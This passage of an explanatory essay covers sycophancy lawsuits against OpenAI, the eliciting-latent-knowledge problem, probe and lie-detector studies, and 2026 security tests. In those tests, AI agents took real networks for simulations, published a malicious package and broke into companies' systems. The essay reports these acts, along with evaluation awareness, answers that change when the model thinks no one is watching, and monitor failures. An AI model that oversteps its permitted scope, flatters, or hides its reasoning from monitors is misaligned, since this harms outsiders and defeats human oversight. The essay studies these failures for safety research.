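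A subpoena could reveal details that OpenAI's own account left out, such as the weight of each reward or what managers knew about users' reactions. These details matter because OpenAI presents the April update as a mistake it failed to catch, while the eight states that sued on 14 October argue that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. OpenAI's May 2025 account is evidence that the company let signs of approval outweigh its testers' doubts, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted the model to mislead people.

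The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge in their complaints as making unfounded claims of safety. Sycophancy is a supporting point. The states cite it and the chatbot's imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to increase engagement and dependence. The complaints also cover dangerous medical advice, children's data and AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. Even if the states win, the result may therefore provide little information about sycophancy itself.

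OpenAI answered that it had built age-specific protections that many other products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate that version, although the states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

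Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Oregon followed on 17 November. Oregon accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children and wants at least $2.035 billion in damages. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that no specific incident in the state had prompted the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

Nobody had reported a settlement between OpenAI and these families or states by the start of December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that month that the families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. One is the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Their case reached the San Francisco court in October, almost eighteen months after OpenAI withdrew the update.

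## A thought experiment about a vault and its camera

Someone who gets flattering advice about a business plan can find out later that the plan was bad, but sometimes the people grading a system have no way to check its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond.

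The building has so many sensors and moving parts that people can't operate it themselves, so an AI system does. The system's predictor takes the camera's pictures so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video gets the highest score from that model.

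That score depends only on the video. If a thief takes the diamond and covers the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place, the video looks as good as if the diamond were safe. The system could also find a plan like this while searching for high-scoring actions, even if no one intended a theft.

The predictor may still contain information about the trick, because it has to take the screen into account to predict what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second component, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" and can use the predictor's internal computations. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the reporter to answer according to that information, which is "latent" in the sense that it is hidden from the people asking.

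A predictor might register the screen but not the theft, because once a perfect screen is up, the pictures are the same whether or not the diamond is behind it. Many discs in Othello likewise make no difference to the next legal move. If the predictor hasn't registered the theft, no reporter could recover from it whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues count only cases where the system has information showing that its answer is wrong, so suppose that another sensor has registered the diamond's removal.

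### Two ways to answer

One possible reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

Suppose that people who see only the camera's pictures grade both reporters on five nights.

| What happens | What the graders believe | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
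|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | It is there | "Yes", marked right | "Yes", marked right |
| A thief takes it in plain view | It is gone | "No", marked right | "No", marked right |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | It is gone | "No", marked right | "No", marked right |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | It is there | "No", marked wrong | "Yes", marked right |
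| The diamond stays, but a trick of the light hides it | It is gone | "Yes", marked wrong | "No", marked right |

On the first three nights the graders judge correctly, and both reporters score three out of three. The score doesn't distinguish between them, just as it didn't reveal that a model was ignoring X-rays when the wording of the questions gave away the answers. Over all five nights, the measure favors the simulator, which scores five even though two of its answers were false, over the translator, which scores three even though all of its answers were true.

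Only predictable mistakes favour the simulator. If a grader presses the wrong button at random on one night in twenty, the simulator can't predict it, and both reporters lose the same number of points on average. But a perfect screen fools everyone who sees it, so the simulator can predict that mistake.

Christiano and colleagues think developers could keep such mistakes rare enough by ignoring answers the graders aren't sure about and rechecking any example that has a surprisingly large effect on the reporter. If training needed only 10,000 examples to find the translator, they argue, it could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They worry more about the case where the graders make no mistakes. The two reporters then get identical scores, so the scores don't determine which one training will produce. If it produces the simulator, the owner finds out after the first theft that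 the camera doesn't show.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world as a diagram of causes and effects, and give the AI system its own, possibly mistaken, version of that diagram.

Let Y be the fact in question, such as whether the diamond is there. An answer y is *truthful* if Y really is y. It is *honest* if y is the system's best guess, which means that for every other possible answer y′,

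P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o).

Here o is everything the system observes, and P is the probability according to its own version of the diagram. By this definition, a system that thinks there is a 51% chance that the diamond is safe answers honestly if it says "yes", though the owner would probably want to know about the 49% chance that the diamond isn't safe.

An honest answer can be false because whoever gives it lacks the information to do better, or has the information but a false picture of the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both cases with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their rare mistakes. Another has perfect linesmen but overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that someone has bribed them.

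Their first theorem gives two conditions under which neither problem arises, so that the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The system's observations must always determine the true answer, and the system must be capable enough. They measure capability by the system's regret, δ, which is the reward it loses compared with the best possible behaviour. An earlier theorem about what capable agents must learn implies that the errors in the system's probabilities are at most Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the environment. The system therefore gives the true answer a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. If Cδ is below one half, the true answer is its best guess.

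If C is 20, for example, regret must be below 0.025. C grows with the number of causes that bear on the question, so a complicated building could require a very capable system. The first condition also fails if the camera is the system's only source of information and the screen is perfect, because the system would then honestly report that the diamond is there when it isn't.

If graders know the truth and reward true answers, even a system that doesn't meet these conditions scores highest by giving its best guess. Problems arise when the graders can't answer the question themselves.

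### How strong is the impossibility result?

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about graders that are sometimes wrong. Both concern "robustly capable" systems, which earn the highest possible expected reward under every set of conditions considered. The researchers call the simulator an "evaluation simulator" because the grader could be a program.

The first result is that if the system can learn to predict the mistakes made during training, every robustly capable system will give the answer the grader expects.

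In the second case, the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In training, the same answers are best whether the goal is to say what is true or to say what the grader will believe. A system that pursues the second goal everywhere therefore gets full marks, and a training procedure that might produce any system with full marks might produce this one. When conditions change and the graders can be fooled, the system starts giving false answers.

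The paper's practical example is a system that learns to evaluate code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict the engineer's judgment, which is wrong when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find.

Almost any real grader meets the condition of being fallible somewhere. The second result depends much more on the assumption that training is *indifferent* between robustly capable systems. The paper defines this to mean that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of them. It follows almost immediately from this assumption that training may produce the simulator.

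But real training methods favour some solutions over others, even when the scores are equal. The theorem shows only that a perfect score can't guarantee honesty, so it would still hold if a method produced the translator 999 times in 1,000. It doesn't estimate how often training fails. The paper's abstract omits the indifference condition, which makes the result sound stronger than it is.

Christiano and colleagues had already looked for ways to favour the translator. One was to penalise complicated reporters, since the simulator has to reproduce a person's whole way of reasoning while the translator only has to find the information about the diamond. But if the predictor describes the vault atom by atom, finding the diamond in that description could be more complicated than simulating a person. They found a similar counterexample for limits on computing time, though they were more hopeful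 about that approach.

The first result has a firmer conclusion but assumes more about the system, and a real system may never learn to predict the graders' rare mistakes. Friedl and colleagues also call a system honest only if all its answers are, so one that copied a single mistake in a million questions would be dishonest. The result is more worrying when predictable mistakes are common, as they were for the shopping assistant. It learned to claim that features were present, though it could still report that they were missing when asked in another way.

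Two other assumptions matter less for the impossibility result than for the reassuring theorem. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and the people divide the world into the same things, so both have a notion of "diamond". If training can fail even then, dropping the assumption won't prevent the failure, but it will make it unclear what an honest answer would be. The reassuring theorem also assumes that answers don't affect the world, but in the vault they help determine which plan the system carries out.

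### Training on better or easier cases

Developers could train the reporter on nights when somebody knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person operate the vault, try to fool a colleague watching, and then provide the correct answer. Developers would now mark the translator's "no" right and the simulator's "yes" wrong on the fourth night in the table.

However, training could then produce a reporter that simulates a more careful person who checks for every trick that people know. That reporter would get full marks and still miss a trick that no person could understand. AI assistants could help people understand more, but the same objection applies to the improved graders. The objection matters if the goal is a guarantee against any future system, but for an actual vault, better graders would still reduce the number of tricks that work.

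Another hope is that a reporter trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this with linear probes in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They trained a probe on easy size comparisons, then used it to find malicious sequences of computer commands. The probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with the larger of two Llama models and 67% of the time with the smaller, where chance is 50%.

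In another test, the smaller model had to identify the correct solution to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. By comparison, adding extra punctuation to a solution usually changed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The methods were apparently detecting what somebody believed, which is also what the simulator reports.

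In another test, statements from a fact-checking website had labels for both accuracy and political leaning. The researchers asked about accuracy, but nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. The models were older and answered without written reasoning, so the effect may be a different size in current ones. But the objection applies to any model, because the translator and the simulator give the same answers on easy cases, where the graders are right.

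### Checking for consistency

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method that needs no correct answers. It searches a model's internal activity for a pattern that is consistent in the way truth is. If the pattern gives "the diamond is there" a score of 0.9, it should give "the diamond is not there" a score of about 0.1. The method also favours confident scores, because otherwise a pattern that gave every statement 0.5 would pass.

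The beliefs of someone fooled by the screen can also pass this test, because that person thinks that the diamond is there and that "the diamond is not there" is false. Canavan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in which the method failed in this way, detecting whether a statement agreed with a character in the prompt rather than whether it was true.

A related method searches for a set of labels that fit together and help the model predict one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports good results on standard tests, but the method did no better than guessing on a deliberately impossible task, in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better one. Searching for consistent labels can bring out a concept that is already prominent in the model, but it can't identify which concept the developers want.

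Christiano and colleagues propose comparing answers across different nights. Suppose a thief does the same thing on two nights, but the screen slips on one of them. The simulator would report a theft only on that night, and the checkers might notice the inconsistency. But a more sophisticated simulator could work out which answers the checkers would find consistent and give those. Whether that would take more computation than translating remains an open question.

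They also suggest training many different reporters and stopping a plan if any of them reports tampering. Canavan and colleagues tested other ways of combining probes. Some combinations resisted the influence of political leaning, but none reliably solved all the problems.

### Reading internal states

If the predictor's internal state contains information about the theft, researchers might be able to find it there directly. Some evidence suggests this can work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) mentions a 2024 experiment in which linear probes recovered correct answers from models that gave wrong ones. *MechELK* (2026) reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive.

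A figure like this is only as reliable as the evidence that the model had the knowledge. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that this evidence is hard to get. To test a lie detector, researchers need models that believe the opposite of what they say, but establishing what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection. In seven existing families of models trained to hide something, Cooney et al. found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

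They therefore trained 13 models that mentioned the hidden belief in their written reasoning but denied it in their replies. One kind assumed that the user was a woman. When asked about the user's gender, it replied that it did not know, but it used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French.

The researchers then compared lie detectors on models told to lie and on models trained to lie. This table shows the median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

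| What the detector uses | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Internal activity when asked "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first detector still scored a random lie higher than a random honest answer about 75% of the time, so part of its fall came from a badly placed cut-off, as with the logic-puzzle models that learned to bluff. Training may not be the only cause either, since the first and third detectors also did badly when the researchers merely instructed a model to hide what it assumed about the user's gender.

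A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples where the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful alongside other evidence but can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

Reading a model's internal states isn't always the best way to uncover hidden information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use facts that the models denied knowing. The most effective techniques for uncovering those facts had the model continue a reply that the researchers had started, without reading its internal states.

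A probe can also detect something other than its intended target. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes probes that fail to separate lying from negation, so they give similar results for "the sky is not blue" and "the sky is green". In the vault, the predictor might represent both where the diamond is and what a person will think. A probe trained on the first three nights in the table could detect either one. The post *two challenges for elk* raises the more general difficulty of distinguishing a system's beliefs from its other representations.

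### Telling the model who is grading

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) instead tell the model during training how reliable its grader is, then ask it to answer as if for an ideal grader.

In their experiment, a small model saw one-digit additions with a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. If the user was wrong, saying "incorrect" earned 1 point and saying "correct" earned s points, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt told the model how easily the grader could be swayed. In the final test, the prompt described a grader who couldn't be swayed at all, a kind of grader the model had never seen in training.

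The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The results varied widely, and in three of the nine runs the model failed to learn the lesson.

The experiment is easier than the vault in an important way, because its model had seen both better and worse graders. Whenever s was below 1, the true answer earned more, and the model could tell from the description when this was so. It only had to extrapolate a little further. The vault's developers could tell the reporter that its graders see only the camera, then ask it to answer for graders who see everything. But if every grader in training missed the same things, the reporter would have no examples of how a better grader's verdicts differ.

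## Test agents that treated the real internet as a simulation

Harris and colleagues told their model the truth about its grader, but in four security tests in 2026, Anthropic unintentionally told its Claude models the falsehood that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet, and they broke into outside organisations' computer systems.

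Anthropic described three of the cases on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In September, it added the fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines the first three in depth.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model had to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and find hidden information, called the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. The prompts did not limit where the models could look for the flag. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to released models, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

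| Model | What it concluded about the systems it reached | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were part of a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | They were part of a sealed copy of the internet | Broke into one company's systems, then stopped when it recognised the company as real |
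| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The company was real but part of the exercise | Downloaded users' data and deleted an account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They belonged to the exercise | Took control of a machine and read one person's personal information |

These tests scored models on whether they found the flag. In a properly sealed test, everything within reach is artificial, so a model that checks whether a system is real scores no higher than one that doesn't. Once the internet was connected, acting without checking harmed outsiders, much as the male beetle's rule for finding females failed once there were bottles. Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but not that nobody had authorised an attack on it.

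### How the models explained the evidence

Mythos 5 planned to publish its package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Early on, it wrote that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and not okay. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation, partly because the date on the computers was in 2026. A model's training text ends some time before people use the model, so the correct date can look like a future one.

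The agent did not seriously reconsider. It wanted a phone number to register an email address, so it searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It guessed that the simulation might include a way to fake the payment. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the agent took them for scripted actors.

The internal research model investigated more carefully. Its target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. It found evidence that this was the real internet, such as genuine security certificates, but also signs of a simulation, such as replies that seemed too fast. It concluded that it was in a simulation, and did so again in 75% of cases when researchers replayed this part of the run.

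Anthropic tested whether the models had read the evidence fairly by showing each item separately to fresh copies of the same models. Copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the items to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly described only 1% that way during the incident. For the internal research model's investigation, the figures were 66% and 31%.

This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The researchers asked the fresh copies directly whether each item looked real, whereas the original models had to raise the question themselves. The copies also didn't see the earlier transcript, which included a false statement about internet access that justified some scepticism. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, then sees independent signs that are each three times as likely on the real internet. The odds still favour a simulation by 99 to 81 after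 four signs, but favour the real internet by 243 to 99 after five.

Mythos 5 saw far more than five signs that the internet was real, but they weren't independent, because someone who builds one realistic website for an exercise will probably build others. The false statement can therefore explain why the model started out sceptical, but it is a poor excuse for never running a systematic check before publishing malware.

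### What changed when researchers edited the evidence

Anthropic also ran a version of the counterfactual test. Researchers went back to a point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, edited what it had just seen, and let it continue. When they added more signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. When they added more signs of a simulation, it almost never wrote this. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, whichever evidence it saw.

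Telling Mythos 5 explicitly that the system was live on the public internet worked better. It then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Opus 4.7 responded instead to information about permission. A record showing that the target was a long-established business barely changed how often it engaged with the company's systems (69% of runs without it, 67% with it). A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. Without such prompting, it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

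The internal research model stopped on its own in the real incident, but this may have been luck. When researchers replayed the moment when it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs, and in none when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one.

### The same fault at Meta and Google

Irregular also tested models for other companies. On 5 August 2026, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw to enter another company's systems during a test, as Gold reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The model reportedly changed something in that company's internal system. Irregular said the incident was caused by the same fault that had affected Anthropic.

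Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, explains that the test's fictional target had the same name as a real company. In one case Gemini guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it found login details in a public repository. It stopped once it identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that it reportedly took no information.

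The cases share a faulty test environment, so they provide little evidence of how often such faults occur. But they involve models from three developers, so the tendency to attack anything reachable from the test environment isn't unique to Anthropic's training.

### False instruction, habit or recklessness?

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up, saying the models had been led, "arguably reasonably", to take real systems for simulated ones. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that month suggest that agents can act against real targets without being told anything false. In ten of 122 runs of a security challenge, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but had not told them what they were forbidden to do there.

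*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) reports that 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier, a security expert, calls this "genie behavior". Willison (2026) quotes a passage from AISI's technical paper in which AISI describes the attempts as unsuccessful, with no known harm.

Another explanation is that the models learned in training to assume that every world is artificial. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias models towards thinking they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that its environment was simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because "it's a sandbox anyway". Many of these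 episodes came from faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable.

The model was right about its surroundings in those episodes, and paying with the card harmed nobody. Anthropic doubts that training directly encouraged such reasoning, because it became less common as training went on. This decline is only weak evidence that the model didn't learn the habit. Some faulty tasks could still have rewarded the behaviour while the overall rate fell, and a model that assumes its world is artificial may never write that assumption down.

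Reckless pursuit of the task best explains Opus 4.7's behaviour, since it knew the company was real. It also fits Mythos 5's response to reminders. When researchers told the model to leave everything outside the task alone, it stopped at once in 90% of runs, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since the reminder. The behaviour also appeared outside hacking exercises. In coding tasks that a model couldn't complete without probing or crossing a simulated boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%.

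However, some of what looks like recklessness was a response to an impossible task that the model had no approved way to leave. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from quitting. When researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four steps of finding its target gone.

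Recklessness is the explanation with the strongest experimental support, because the models often acted the same way when the evidence about whether the internet was real changed. The false statement clearly made the incidents more likely. A habit formed in artificial worlds is a plausible cause, but unproven.

### Anthropic's judgement and its critics

By September, Anthropic had withdrawn part of its earlier view. It said it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and because they acted recklessly. It still found that the models had pursued only the tasks they were given, had not coordinated with other agents, and had never tried to conceal evidence of their actions.

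Two of its results complicate the finding on concealment. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, but in 27% when researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. The model's mistaken reasoning could also have hidden the attack without the model intending it. An AI monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions as suspicious when it could read the reasoning, and about half when the reasoning was removed.

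It remains uncertain whether Mythos 5 internally registered that the internet was real. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 19% of the 234 steps where the model referred to a simulation, the translation contained a sign that the surroundings were real. But the translations can include invented content, and Anthropic treats the result as only a weak hint.

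Early outside commentary focused on other problems. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* treats the cases as failures to contain a test. Anthropic's later experiments only partly support that view. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who mocked the July disclosure as boasting, and asks whether the models were really escaping on their own. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to question its containment, its monitoring and how it decides to reduce safeguards for tests.

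### Can models tell a test from real use?

Developers already worry that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had observed. Yet a later version, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into a real company.

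These findings are compatible, because a model that labels every situation a test would correctly label every test. A tester also needs to know how often the model labels real use a test.

Anthropic's newer models were better at recognizing real systems. Researchers cut off the Mythos 5 and internal research model transcripts just before a harmful step and asked models whether the systems were real. Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that they were real in about 65% and 79% of its answers for the two sets of transcripts, compared with at most about 22% for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Other models had taken most of those steps, so the answers may not predict how Mythos 5.1 would judge its own surroundings.

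In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated. That was true, so these runs can't show whether the models would have stopped on the real internet. The automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all three figures.

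### Harm, detection and repairs

The outside organisations lost control of private data. In the Opus 4.7 case, the model obtained login details and several hundred rows from a live database. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour. The 15 systems that installed it probably all belonged to security companies that were checking new software in isolation, which limited the damage. Anthropic did not estimate the financial cost.

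Anthropic took much longer to detect the incidents. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and found three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April, and the affected organisations had not noticed. Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs missed the Opus 4.6 case, which had happened in January and came to light in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

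Google learned of its incidents in late July and confirmed them publicly on 18 September, after a newspaper had reported them. The company had felt they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). AISI acted much faster. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained the incident within about an hour.

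Irregular says it has fixed all known faults. Anthropic now has monitors that halt a run if a model probes the boundary of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and it sets requirements for partners that test models without safeguards. It has added an impossible capture-the-flag task to its pre-release checks and removed or repaired many faulty training tasks. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

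### What would show that training caused the error?

Anthropic found no single root cause, but one of its experiments shows that training can change the behaviour. The company had prepared training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

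Researchers later resumed Mythos 5's training from a point midway through, using a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This shows that the added tasks reduced the bias, but it doesn't show that artificial worlds had created it.

A direct test would train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one only in artificial worlds and the other also on some live systems, where it would lose points for touching anything outside the task. The developer would then place both copies in sealed and live environments that were otherwise matched, and vary whether the prompt described the internet connection correctly, falsely or not at all. If the copy trained only in artificial worlds attacked live systems more often under the same prompt, its training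 would be the cause. If both copies attacked only after a false description, the operator's statement would be the better explanation. If the copies attacked a system even after writing that it was real and off limits, the problem would be recklessness.

The developer would have to own all the live systems, so that no outsider was at risk, and also make them look as if they belonged to someone else. Anthropic's researchers had a similar problem with their simulated exercise. A language model had written the messages that supposedly came from people, and this could reveal that the exercise was simulated.

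## When success does require an accurate model of the world

The agents that mistook the internet for a simulation were right about much else. Mythos 5 had to know how registries, sign-up forms and databases work to publish a malicious package and enter a company's database. One could argue that a capable system can't drift far from the facts, because its errors would make it fail.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this claim. They assume an environment with a finite number of states. The agent sees the current state and takes an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on that state and action. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities.

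The agent receives goals such as "go to the lever, pull it and see the door open". A goal can have up to n steps in order and can offer alternatives joined by "or". The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every such goal, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

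Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. If the agent can handle goals of up to 101 steps with a failure rate of 10%, the estimate of that probability is within 0.07 of the true value. With goals of up to 1,001 steps, the estimate is about as close even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one. An agent that achieves very long goals at all must therefore contain a good model. The theorem holds however the agent was built or trained.

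### Reading a probability from a choice of bets

The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose a robot must either press the red button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pulls of the lever, or press the blue button and then have it open more than k times. The first button it presses shows which bet it has chosen. The lever opens the door 70% of the time, so the chances of winning each bet are as follows:

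| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most |

The best possible agent switches from blue to red when k reaches 7 because the lever has a 70% chance of opening the door. If the chance were 40%, the agent would switch at 4. The observer can therefore infer the robot's estimate of that chance from when it switches, without asking what it believes.

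A less capable robot gives a rougher answer. With a failure rate of 50%, it may choose the worse bet when k is 6 or 7, because that bet still wins more than half as often as the better one. It must choose the better bet at 5 and 8, so it first presses red at 6, 7 or 8. The observer learns that the probability is roughly between 0.6 and 0.8, and can narrow that range with more pulls.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The models recovered from these agents were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

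An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need a world model. If it prefers one lever to another, the levers might work 90% and 80% of the time, or 20% and 10%. An observer can tell from the choice which lever works more often, but not how often either one works. A second theorem in the paper shows that nobody can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour.

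### Agents that act at random

The original proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and can see the whole state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that randomises might press red on some occasions and blue on others, so a single press reveals little. But if it is competent, it has to favour the better bet. Suppose the better bet wins with probability ½ + ε. Cifuentes shows that the agent must choose it with a probability of at least

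1 − δ/2 − δ/(4ε).

If the better bet wins 80% of the time and the failure rate is at most 20%, this comes to 1 − 0.1 − 0.17, or about 73%. An observer who repeats the question can see which button the agent favours and find the value of k where its preference changes.

For random agents, the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets wins half the time overall, whatever the lever does, so we can't learn anything about the lever from its choices. But it still wins at least half as often as the best possible agent, so a failure rate of one half would allow it.

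Cifuentes also requires the agent to master a narrower range of goals. The bet on "at most six openings in ten" joins 848 different sequences of openings and failures with "or". The new proof needs only goals that join two sequences, and its estimate improves faster as the goals get longer.

### An accurate model of which world?

The probabilities in the theorem describe the environment in which the agent is competent. If a company trains a robot in a simulator where a lever works 70% of the time, but the real lever sticks and works only 40% of the time, success in the simulator guarantees that the robot encodes the 70% figure. Likewise, an agent that excels at sealed hacking exercises must contain a good model of those exercises, in which nothing belongs to an outsider.

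A robot that did equally well with the real lever would have to contain the right figure for it. The theorem is therefore a strong argument about systems whose success people have measured in actual use, over long and varied tasks. It supports much weaker conclusions about a system that has only shown excellent scores in training. The taxi model that gave nearly perfect directions had only one kind of task, and it failed when researchers added detours.

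Coping with new environments also takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. Richens and colleagues compare their result with an earlier one by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together. An agent can achieve every goal there without knowing which one triggers the other, but it needs to know once somebody unplugs one of them.

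Even in the right environment, the model may leave out rare events, which include many of the outcomes people most want to avoid. If pulling the lever starts a fire once in a thousand times, the theorem allows an error of almost 0.005 in that probability for an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of up to 101 steps. That is nearly five times the true probability, so the agent could treat fires as impossible.

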